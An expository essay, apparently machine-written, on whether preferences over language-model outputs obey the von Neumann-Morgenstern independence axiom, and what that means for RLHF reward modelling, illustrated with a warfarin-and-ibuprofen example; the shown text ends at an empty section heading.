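# Do human preferences over language-model outputs satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom?

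## What does the independence axiom say about model outputs?

The independence axiom is a condition on how someone ranks risky options. If a person prefers A to B, and both options are changed to have the same chance of yielding a third option, C, instead, the person must prefer the changed A to the changed B. This holds for any C and any chance short of certainty. The axiom is one of four behind expected utility theory, the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out that theory in the 1940s without stating this axiom. In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker trace its first appearance in print to two 1950 papers, by Jacob Marschak and John Nash. They credit Edmond Malinvaud with showing in 1952 that von Neumann and Morgenstern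 had implicitly assumed it.

The axiom matters for language models because of how developers train them. A chatbot draws its answer to a question at random from many possible answers, and a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raises the average score of the answers it draws. Ranking models by average score makes sense for someone whose preferences obey the axiom, but not in general for anyone else.

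### From comparisons to an average score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People then compare outputs, and the developer trains a second model to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third when training InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT followed.

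In the comparison step, a rater, usually a paid worker but sometimes an ordinary user, reads a prompt with two outputs and says which is better. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from an accompanying course, shows three versions of this step: ChatGPT offering a user two outputs side by side, a public comparison site that allows ties, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on which raters also marked how much better one output was. Before training, developers usually discard most of this detail and reduce each judgement to one "chosen" output and one "rejected" output.

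The model that learns from these pairs is the reward model, which gives every output a single score. It rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns a gap in scores into a chance of winning the comparison:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs, and r is the score. If the scores are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred. An output that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. To fit the scores, the developer minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data. The penalty for a single pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen output two points higher than the rejected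 one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower.

The formula infers how much better one output is than another from how often people pick it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this frequency is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate health information to dangerous misinformation. Because the win rates match, the formula gives both pairs the same score gap. They add that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair, so the frequency can't be observed.

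In the last step the developer looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of outputs drawn from π. The second is a penalty for differing from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the penalty's weight. Independence matters for the first term's use of an average rather than, say, the worst score or the share of outputs that meet some threshold.

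### A policy is a lottery

Engineers call the language model in this setting a policy, a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over outputs. Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. Stefánsson stresses in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that this is a technical term, which covers any option that could turn out in different ways if the chooser knows the probabilities or acts as if they did. Language models fit this definition unusually well because they write output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

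Suppose someone on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. Output A explains that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist about another painkiller. Output B says only that some painkillers don't go well with some medicines. Output C tells the person to take as much ibuprofen as they like. The developer prefers A to B and B to C.

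A mixture pA + (1 − p)C is a policy that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, so no single reply contains both. With p = 0.99, on average 99 of every 100 askers get the clear answer and one gets the dangerous advice.

### The four axioms

Let L, M and N be any lotteries, including those that always give the same output. L ≽ M means "L is at least as good as M", and L ≻ M means "L is better than M".

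Completeness means that the developer can compare any two lotteries L and M, so L ≽ M or M ≽ L. This includes awkward pairs, such as B for certain and a 0.99 chance of A with a 0.01 chance of C. The game theorist Robert Aumann, quoted by Stefánsson, found this the most questionable of the axioms because it requires judgments about choices nobody will ever face.

Transitivity requires that if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N, so preferences cannot be circular. For example, a developer who ranks A over B and B over C must also rank A over C.

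Continuity concerns trade-offs. If L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N

For the warfarin question, this means that the mostly clear policy beats the reliably vague one if its chance of C is small enough, and loses if that chance is large enough. Many people resist this idea. In an old example that Stefánsson takes up, they say they would refuse, at any odds, a gamble between losing their life and winning £10. Stefánsson replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, which carries a small risk of death.

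Then comes independence. For all lotteries L, M and N, and every p above 0 and up to 1,

L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain the independence axiom with a biased coin. If the coin lands heads, you get the same thing whichever option you picked. If it lands tails, you get what your option provides. Your preference between the options should then depend only on what each gives you on tails. They liken the axiom to cancellation in algebra, where a term that appears on both sides drops out.

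Suppose one policy gives the clear answer (A) with probability p = 0.9 and the dangerous advice (C) otherwise, while a second policy gives the vague answer (B) with the same probability and C otherwise. The independence axiom requires a developer who prefers A to B to prefer the first policy. This holds even at p = 0.01, when both policies give the dangerous advice 99% of the time. Conversely, a developer who prefers the first policy must prefer A to B. The same requirements apply if C is a superb answer instead of a dangerous one. A developer who prefers A to B but considers the two policies equally unfit for release violates the axiom.

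Independence is easy to confuse with continuity because both seem to be about tolerating C. Independence compares options that carry the same probability of C, while continuity compares options in which that probability differs. Someone who would never accept any chance of C in return for a clearer answer violates continuity but may still satisfy independence.

Stefánsson lists a further axiom that others leave implicit, the reduction of compound lotteries. Under this axiom, only the final probabilities matter, however many stages produced them. One policy might give C one time in ten because of ordinary sampling, and another because a hidden switch sends every tenth user to a worse model. If the overall chances are the same, the developer should rank them equally.

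Someone's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms exactly when outcomes can be assigned utilities so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Lambert's textbook describes the theorem as giving designers "license" to fit a single reward score. According to the lecture, practically none of the conditions hold for RLHF data, because preferences drift while people label, depend on framing, can go in circles, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. These are serious objections, but they concern whether raters have a stable ranking at all. None of them involves a mixture, so they don't settle whether preferences satisfy independence.

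### Adding an option to the menu

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) has a similar name but is a different condition. Roughly, it requires that adding a third option not change how people choose between the first two. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a precise version, in which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options is the same in every set of options that contains both.

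Their example is a set of messages that guess someone's favourite pet. Half the population likes dogs and half likes cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices. If "feline" is added, dog lovers still choose "dog" and cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", which gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" changes from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA even though everyone's choices are reasonable. The standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model to longer menus assumes IIA, so it keeps the ratio at 1:1 and predicts a third of the choices for each message.

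Xu and colleagues judge that the flaw isn't pronounced when raters compare pairs of outputs. It gets worse when raters choose from longer lists. In one experiment, each list held one output from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, and the fitted reward model scored GPT-3.5's outputs higher even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. This can happen through vote-splitting. If 70% of annotators favour the GPT-4 style and split evenly among its three outputs, each gets about 23%, and the lone GPT-3.5 output wins with 30%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also reports a reversal, in a simulation where the RLHF-trained policy almost always produced the majority's preferred option out of two, but switched almost entirely to the other one when a third option was added.

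This violation of IIA is a real problem for RLHF, but it is different from a violation of independence. The pet example involves no chance, because people get the message they pick. When A and B are each mixed with C, the menu still has two options, and C is a possible outcome of both. Neither condition implies the other. Every dog lover and cat lover in the example could maximise expected utility while the population as a whole violates IIA. A developer could also satisfy IIA by having one fixed ranking of all lotteries, whatever the menu, but violate independence by ranking A above B and the mixture of B and C above the mixture of A and C.

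### Pasting the same passage into both texts

Adding the same dangerous paragraph to the end of both A and B, then asking the rater to choose again, is not a reliable test of the axiom, even though a reversed preference would seem to violate independence.

Adding C to the end of A and B doesn't create the mixtures the axiom describes, because a reader takes in the whole text. If C follows A's clear warning about bleeding, the reply contradicts itself, which might make the person stop and check. Or A's clear, competent opening might make the bad advice more convincing, in which case B plus C is safer. A rater could reasonably prefer either. A plus C and B plus C are new outputs, and the axiom doesn't limit how anyone ranks them.

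Von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on this difference. They wrote that the two alternatives in a mixture are "mutually exclusive, so that no possibility of complementarity" arises. Two goods are complementary when having one makes the other worth more, as in Fishburn and Wakker's example of a left and a right shoe. The economist Paul Samuelson had hesitated over the axiom before 1950. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), he attributed his change of mind to "much brooding" over the words "mutually-exclusive".

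*The Early Debates*, HET Website's history of these arguments, makes the same point with a travel example. One agency gives you a ticket to Paris, another a ticket to London, and you prefer Paris. Both then announce a 20% chance that you will get vouchers for London theatres instead of the ticket. The vouchers would go well with a trip to London, but that is no reason to switch agencies, because nobody who wins them gets the flight as well. Now suppose the 20% chance is of a film set in Paris, again instead of the ticket. Someone who has just missed a trip to Paris might watch the film regretting their bad luck, and might choose the London agency to avoid that. This reversal does bear on the axiom, because the ticket and the film never arrive together.

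Pasted texts test a different condition, which Fishburn and Wakker call conjoint independence. Under this condition, if two options share some parts, the preference between them shouldn't depend on what those parts are. Good writing often violates it. Shakerinava and colleagues also need this distinction in their mathematics of event sequences. Independence alone doesn't imply that putting the same event at the front of two sequences leaves the preference between them unchanged, so they add an axiom they call memorylessness.

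### Whose preferences, and over what?

"Human preferences" could mean the preferences of the rater, the user or the developer. Whitfill and Slocum use the developer's, which avoids having to combine the preferences of people who disagree. But the labels come from raters, and Lambert lists as open questions whether raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether their judgements at work apply to the people who use the product.

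The argument from mutual exclusivity depends on whose preferences are considered. A user who asks once about ibuprofen gets either A or C, not both. A developer who serves the 0.9 mixture to a million such users can expect about 900,000 clear answers and 100,000 dangerous ones, all under the same company's name. For the developer, A and C occur together and might well interact.

Raters usually rank single outputs, but the independence axiom is about preferences over lotteries. For one prompt, a lottery is the probability distribution over the outputs a policy might give. A whole model has one such lottery for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum start from preferences over whole models and derive preferences for a single prompt by comparing two models that differ only on that prompt. A ranking of single outputs, such as A over B over C, can't show whether someone obeys independence, because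 people who obey it and people who violate it can share that ranking. A test of the axiom needs at least one question about a mixture of outputs.

Finally, a claim about the axiom may concern what people prefer or what they should prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that expected utility theory mispredicts many real decisions, and that this doesn't settle whether people should follow it. For a given prompt, one question is whether someone who prefers output A to output B also prefers a policy that produces either A or C to one that produces either B or C, when the chance of C is the same in both. Whether they should is a separate question, and so is whether a dataset of comparisons between single outputs could reveal which policy they prefer.

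## Why does training on average reward depend on the axiom?

The average score in RLHF matches a developer's preferences over policies only if the value of a policy is the sum of its outputs' values, weighted by their probabilities. Economists call such preferences linear in the probabilities. Independence is the axiom that makes them linear, and the three replies to the warfarin question illustrate how: the clear answer (A), the vague one (B) and the dangerous one (C).

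### From indifference to an average

We can give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer. To place B between them, we offer the developer a choice between a policy that always gives B and one that mixes A and C, and vary the mixture until the developer has no preference. If this happens when the mixture gives A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time, B has a utility of 0.99. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) builds the same kind of scale from bananas, strawberries and coconuts, and attributes the existence of a mixture that leaves the chooser indifferent mainly to continuity.

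The next step, replacing B with the mixture inside a larger policy, needs independence. Take a policy that gives A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%. The developer is indifferent between B and the 99:1 mixture of A and C, so under independence the developer must also be indifferent between this policy and one that replaces B with the mixture. The new policy produces only A and C. Its chance of A is 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.9475, and its chance of C is 0.0525.

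Any policy over the three outputs reduces to a mixture of A and C in this way, and the developer prefers whichever mixture has more A. (This is independence again, because two such mixtures differ only in some share of cases where one gives A and the other gives C.) So the developer ranks policies by

U(π) = 1 × π(A) + 0.99 × π(B) + 0 × π(C)

where π(A) is the probability that policy π gives A, and so on. This is the expected-utility formula. With more outputs, the same substitution works for each in turn, and U(π) becomes the sum of π(y)u(y) over every output y. By this measure the policy above, at 0.9475, is worse than one that always gives the vague answer, at 0.99.

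The argument also runs in the other direction. For any lotteries L, M and N, a ranking by averages gives

U(pL + (1 − p)N) − U(pM + (1 − p)N) = p × [U(L) − U(M)]

If L and M are each mixed with N in the same proportion, N cancels out of the difference between the mixtures' average scores, so the sign of the difference depends only on L and M. Machina (1990) points out in *Choice Under Uncertainty* that independence is equivalent to linearity in the probabilities. Anyone who ranks policies by average score therefore obeys the axiom, whatever the scores are. Training on average reward imposes independence on the finished model even if no rater, user or developer has preferences that satisfy it.

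### Straight, parallel lines

Economists often draw this result as a triangle. The horizontal axis shows the probability of C, the vertical axis shows the probability of A, and the rest is the probability of B. The policy that always gives B is at the bottom left corner, the one that always gives A is at the top, and the one that always gives C is at the bottom right. Policies are better the higher or further left they are.

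Lines in the triangle connect policies that the developer likes equally. One line runs from the always-B corner to the 99:1 mixture on the sloping side, rising 99 units for each unit it moves to the right. Yildiz, in *14.12 Game Theory Lecture Notes Theory of Choice*, derives the shape of these lines from the axioms. They are straight because mixing two equally good policies gives a policy that is just as good as either. They are parallel because mixing every policy on the first line half-and-half with C shrinks the line towards the always-C corner without changing its direction, and under independence the new policies must be equally good as one another.

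One slope therefore fixes the developer's preferences over the whole triangle. In this example, the developer would accept a 0.1 percentage point increase in the chance of C if the chance of A rose by 9.9 points and the chance of B fell by 10. Because the lines are parallel, this exchange rate is the same for a policy that never gives dangerous advice and for one that gives it half the time. This is a strong commitment, and someone who sees a special difference between no dangerous answers and a few will not want to make it.

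The ranking of policies depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. If B had a utility of 0.5, the three outputs would keep the same ranking, but the 70/25/5 policy would average 0.825 and beat the reliably vague one. More generally, Yildiz points out that replacing every utility with its square root preserves the ranking of outcomes that are certain but changes the ranking of lotteries. The axioms guarantee that some set of scores gives the right averages, but a reward model fitted to comparisons may not have learned those scores.

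The KL penalty in the RLHF objective isn't an average of fixed scores, because it depends on the policy's own probabilities. Whitfill and Slocum treat the penalty as a limit on which models are available, so the developer's preferences can still be linear in those probabilities.

### Averaging over prompts

A deployed model answers many prompts, and RLHF also averages reward across prompts. A developer may have to choose between a model that answers medical questions better and one that writes better poems, so this averaging must be justified as a way to compare whole models.

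Whitfill and Slocum supply one in their Theorem A.1. Let x range over a finite set of prompts and y over a finite set of outputs, and let π(y|x) be the probability that model π gives output y to prompt x. A developer's preferences over models satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function r(x, y) such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher value of

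V(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) r(x, y)

Whitfill and Slocum prove it with a theorem from David Kreps's 1988 textbook on choice. The theorem covers choices made when nobody knows the probabilities, and it uses a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. In that framework, a bet assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world. In a horse race, for example, the state is which horse wins, and each result might entitle the holder to a different lottery ticket. A language model has the same mathematical form, with prompts in place of states, so the theorem can be applied to it.

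This setup leaves out an assumption economists usually make, that a prize is worth the same whichever state occurs. Here, that would mean an output is equally good whatever the prompt. This is plainly false of chatbots, since a correct answer to the warfarin question is a useless reply to a request for a poem. Without the assumption, the reward r(x, y) must reflect both how good y is as a reply to x and how much x counts, whether because many people ask it or because a bad answer could hurt someone.

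The theorem rules out some attitudes that a developer might well have. Suppose there are two medical prompts, and a model can be right or wrong on each. Write RW for a model that is right on the first and wrong on the second, and so on. A developer might think that two dangerous errors do more than twice the damage of one, because two look like a pattern. But consider a half-and-half mixture of RR and WW, and a half-and-half mixture of RW and WR. Under both, each prompt gets the right answer half the time. Since a model in this framework is nothing more than a list of probabilities for each prompt, the two mixtures are the same model and must have the same value. Linearity then gives V(RR) + V(WW) = V(RW) + V(WR), or

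V(RR) − V(RW) = V(WR) − V(WW)

Fixing the second prompt is worth exactly the same whether or not the model gets the first one right.

This is easier to accept for bets on horses, because only one horse wins and only one lottery ticket comes into play. A deployed model, however, answers both prompts. If one coin toss sets its answers for the whole deployment, a toss between RR and WW risks two errors together, while a toss between RW and WR guarantees exactly one. A developer could reasonably care about that difference, but the framework cannot represent it. The borrowed mathematics is valid, but the argument from mutual exclusivity supports it less here than it does for horse bets.

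### What comparisons leave out

Theorem A.2 establishes how much freedom there is in choosing r. Two functions r₁ and r₂ represent the same preferences over models exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a and some b that may vary from prompt to prompt. Adding ten points to every reply to the warfarin question changes nothing, because every model has to answer that question and so every model gains ten points. Multiplying the scores for that prompt by ten does matter, because it makes the prompt count for ten times as much against all the others. The number a has to be the same everywhere.

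Raters compare outputs to the same prompt, so their comparisons give no direct evidence about this common scale. Whitfill and Slocum use this gap to prove that no algorithm that learns only from comparisons of which output is better can always pick the developer's favourite model (Theorem 4.1). This holds however many comparisons the algorithm has, and even if the developer's preferences satisfy all four axioms.

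The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The first model is better on the warfarin question, and the second is better on the poem. Two developers agree about every comparison between replies to the same prompt, but one cares more about the warfarin question and prefers the first model, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers the second. Their comparisons produce identical datasets, so any algorithm given that data picks the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

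Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two models compared on three prompts. The first model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement of 100, and the second is better on each of the other two by 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first has a far higher total.

To learn how a developer weighs different prompts, we have to ask them to compare an improvement on one prompt with an improvement on another. Questions about mixtures of outputs for a single prompt are not enough, because the two developers in the proof can agree about all of those mixtures as well and still weigh the prompts differently.

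Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse output with the better one. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that, with answers for every pair of outputs to every prompt, training on average reward always selects the developer's favourite among the available models. This assumes that the raters' answers reflect the developer's preferences and that a dollar is worth the same throughout. It also assumes independence, because the proof starts from Theorem A.1. Better data can repair the problem in Theorem 4.1, but the repaired method still depends on the axiom. (They also tried the method on real raters, an experiment that a later section describes.)

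### Averaging over people

The argument so far involves only the developer's preferences. But the comparisons come from many people, and a developer may want the model that is best for its users on average. The usual justification for adding up different people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955.

Harsanyi started from individuals who each have preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Society's ranking of the same lotteries must satisfy the axioms too. ("Society" here can mean anyone who has to rank options on behalf of a group, including a developer.) One condition links the two levels: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent as well. It follows that society ranks lotteries by the expected value of

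W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is a fixed weight. Getting equal weights takes a further assumption that society treats people symmetrically.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk work through the proof with two people, Ann and Bob. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a personal scale on which a banana is worth 1 and a coconut 0. An apple is worth a to Ann, and a strawberry is worth s to Bob. On society's scale, two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts are worth 0. They want to find x, the social value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

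The argument begins with two coin tosses. In the first, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry if the coin lands heads, and both get a coconut if it lands tails. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Neither has any reason to prefer one toss to the other, so society must rank the tosses equally.

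Next they value the outcomes of the second toss. If Bob gets a coconut regardless, only Ann's interests are at stake. For Ann, an apple is as good as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. If w is the social value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth aw. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth sv, where v is the social value of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob. Putting these values into the two coin tosses gives 0.5x = 0.5(aw + sv), so x = aw + sv, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

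The last step replaces outcomes in a coin toss with lotteries of equal social value, which requires society's ranking to satisfy independence. The individuals' preferences must satisfy it too, because society's ranking follows Ann's when a choice affects only her. If her preferences over her own lotteries violated independence, society's ranking would violate it in the same cases, and the theorem's premises would contradict each other.

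Economists first acclaimed Harsanyi's work as a breakthrough in social ethics, but Amartya Sen later criticised it as hardly relevant to the subject (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2018). Critics often object that the utilities come from choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off anyone is. Others reject the independence axiom for society's preferences, some on grounds of fairness.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem as the reason for training a model on the average utility of its users. It acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities apply to outcomes that are certain, whereas the theorem concerns lotteries. Harsanyi's utilities predict how a person chooses between lotteries, while the paper's utilities predict how often a person picks one fixed output over another. The difference matters because the two sets of utilities could rank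 outputs in the same order but space them differently, and an average over people depends on the spacing. To connect them, someone would have to ask users about lotteries over outputs.

Even if the average is the right goal, comparisons may not reveal it. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users prefer the first of two outputs by 1 point, and 30% prefer the second by 3 points. On average, the first output is worse by 0.2 points. But if each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the first output wins about 53% of comparisons, and standard RLHF gives it the higher score. Strengthening the minority's preference doesn't change this, because those users already reject the first output almost every time and can't reject it much more often.

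Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a limit on how well any method can do. They compare the highest average utility that any policy could achieve with the average that the trained policy does achieve, and take the ratio in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β measures how reliably users choose the output they like more. When each user supplies one comparison, the worst-case ratio is at least

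(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, a user picks an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 about 99% of the time. The ratio is still at least 2.5, so for some populations no method can be relied on for more than about 40% of the achievable average, even with unlimited data. RLHF can do much worse once the KL limit applies. Its worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with β or have no upper limit, depending on how the developer selects the pairs.

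Like the theorem about prompts, these results concern what we can learn from comparisons. Gölz and colleagues assume that the value of a policy is the average of the values of its outputs, so their bounds are not evidence for or against independence.

### Rewards for each step

RLHF as described so far gives one score to a finished reply. In much of reinforcement learning, a system instead collects a reward after each action and tries to maximise the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals fits this pattern, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what the hypothesis requires.

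The four axioms give a utility to each complete history, meaning the whole sequence of observations and actions. The reward for a step can then be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that amount may depend on everything that came before, so computing it could require a perfect memory. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. If the same step t comes before two possible continuations, the strength of the preference between them must change by a factor γ(t) that depends on t alone. The utility of a history then breaks down as

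u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is the discount on what follows. The fifth axiom is an addition to independence and not a substitute for it, so developers who reward a model step by step take on a further assumption.

### When scores stop being enough

All of these averages let a developer judge a policy by scoring its outputs one at a time. Without independence, even perfectly accurate scores don't determine which policy people prefer.

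Two developers can agree completely about single outputs and still value policies differently. Suppose both would pay $100 to replace the dangerous answer with the clear one, and $99 to replace it with the vague one. One values a policy at the average of these amounts across its outputs. The other dislikes unpredictability and subtracts a tenth of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values of the policy's outputs are spread. This rule is crude, but it doesn't affect how the second developer values single outputs, because a policy that always gives the same output has no spread.

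| Policy | Average | Average minus a tenth of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | $99.00 | $99.00 |
| 99.5% A, 0.5% C | $99.50 | $98.79 |
| 50% B, 50% C | $49.50 | $44.55 |
| 49.75% A, 50.25% C | $49.75 | $44.75 |

The developer who averages reward prefers the second policy to the first, while the developer who dislikes unpredictability prefers the first. In the last two rows, each policy is mixed half-and-half with C. The developer who dislikes unpredictability now prefers the mixture containing the second policy, and this reversal violates independence.

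A reward model can represent only one of these developers, because it can't adjust an output's score for what else the policy might have produced. Given perfect data, it would learn the same scores from either developer. Maximising the average score would then favour the second policy in both cases, which is the wrong choice for the developer who dislikes unpredictability.

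## When can an unacceptable third output change a preference?

A developer who calls output C unacceptable may mean only that it is extremely bad. Another may mean that no improvement elsewhere could justify any chance of C, and a third that a model must not produce C more than, say, 2% of the time. All three can rank A above B and B above C, but they differ over mixtures of these outputs, and only some of their rules violate independence.

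### A very low score

Suppose the clear answer to the warfarin question (A) has a utility of 1, the vague one (B) 0.8 and the dangerous one (C) −100. Mixing a 10% chance of C into A and into B gives

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.28

The developer still prefers the mixture with A. Its lead has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.18, and making C worse wouldn't shrink it further, because C cancels out of the difference.

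A finite score can represent a very strict attitude toward C. This developer would accept a chance q of C to get A instead of B only if 1 − 101q is more than 0.8, so q must be below about 1 in 505. If C had a utility of −1,000,000, q would have to be below about 1 in 5 million.

With these utilities, the developer might well refuse to release either mixture. If releasing nothing is worth 0, both −9.1 and −9.28 are worse. But rejecting both mixtures doesn't show that the developer's preference between them has disappeared. To find out, we would have to ask which one the developer would release if they had to release one.

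An even split among raters can mislead in the same way. Suppose people choose between policies according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using these utilities, and pick A over B 55% of the time. If both policies have a 10% chance of producing C and otherwise produce A or B, people pick the one with A 54.5% of the time. If the chance of C is 99%, they pick it 50.05% of the time. A researcher would need about four million choices to distinguish 50.05% from an even split. With a few hundred, C would appear to have erased the preference.

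### A penalty for failing

Some developers keep two numbers for each model, its average quality and its failure rate, and subtract a fixed penalty λ for each failure:

V(π) = average quality − λ × P(unacceptable output)

This is still averaging, because subtracting λ from the score of every unacceptable output gives the same total. If λ is 50 and C has a quality of 0, the mixtures with a 10% chance of C score −4.1 and −4.28, and the gap is again 0.18.

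Economists have studied the general version, in which people care about their overall chance of reaching some target as well as about how much they get. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, showed that this is equivalent to expected utility with a utility function that jumps at the target. With such a jump, two medical replies that differ by one careless phrase might fall on opposite sides of the target and score 50 points apart. The jump doesn't violate the continuity axiom, which is about small changes in probability, not in quality. Diecidue, Levy and Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, looked for a jump at zero in two lottery experiments and found no support for one, though gains and losses in a lottery are very different from dangerous medical advice.

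The result changes if the developer subtracts a fixed penalty from any policy that can produce C, however rarely it does. A company might score policies this way if its first scandal would do nearly all the damage. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and one policy gives A 99.9% of the time and C 0.1% of the time. It scores 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499, which is less than B's 0.8, since B has no penalty. If we mix a 10% chance of C into both, both get the penalty, and the scores become 0.399 for the first policy and 0.22 for B. The preference reverses because B no longer avoids the penalty, so this rule violates independence.

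### Infinitely bad

Someone who thinks no finite utility is low enough for C might assign it minus infinity. This erases the preference between A and B when each is mixed with a 10% chance of C, because 90% of 1 plus 10% of minus infinity and 90% of 0.8 plus 10% of minus infinity both equal minus infinity. The same happens at any chance of C above zero, so the rule violates independence.

Assigning an outcome a utility of minus infinity also leads to absurd advice. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that would each cure a patient's fatal disease. Their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If death has a utility of minus infinity, the three drugs are equally good, yet the doctor should obviously give the third. People who think an outcome is infinitely bad would presumably still want it to be less likely.

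### Ranking by risk first

The lexicographic rule avoids this problem. It ranks policies by their chance of C, lowest first, and uses average quality only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Each policy gets a pair of numbers, the negative of its chance of C followed by its average quality. If both mixtures have a 10% chance of C and C has a quality of 0, the mixture with A gets (−0.1, 0.9) and the mixture with B gets (−0.1, 0.72). Their chances of C are equal, so the mixture with A ranks higher because its average quality is higher. The rule also ranks the doctor's three drugs correctly.

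Mixing shrinks a difference in risk but can't reverse it, just as with a difference in average scores, and a tie stays a tie. So the lexicographic rule satisfies independence.

Preferring B to every mixture of A and C violates continuity rather than independence. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, each outcome has a list of utilities instead of one. The person compares options by their average first utility, and uses each later utility only to break ties. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* derives a related result directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, requiring continuity only among some of the options.

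Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many numbers the list contains. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two are enough if continuity holds among the safe outcomes and a single outcome satisfies their Safety First axiom. Under this axiom, adding any chance of that outcome to a safe lottery makes it worse than every other safe lottery.

If the developer's preferences satisfy independence, this refusal also applies when both options carry some chance of C. The developer prefers B for certain to A with any chance of C, including a chance of 5.26%. Suppose both options are mixed with a 5% chance of C. The first then has a 5% chance of C and otherwise gives B. The second has a 10% chance of C (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526) and otherwise gives A. By independence, the developer must still prefer the first, no matter how much better A is than B. The same argument works for chances of 9.999% and 10%. Many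 people who say "never C" would not go that far. They might insist on a perfect record but think that a thousandth of a percentage point hardly matters once a model fails one time in ten. Those people violate independence, and the lexicographic rule does not describe them.

The rule is also very demanding. Smith describes someone deciding whether to drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache. If the drive has a one in 100 million chance of killing somebody, and lives take priority over headaches, the lexicographic rule requires staying home, however many people have headaches. The same problem arises with language models because, unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens, every possible output has some probability, including every dangerous one. Two models will almost never tie exactly on risk, so average quality will almost never affect which one is preferred. Shakerinava and colleagues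 accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where nobody would trade one goal for the other, and that such cases may be uncommon.

### A limit on risk

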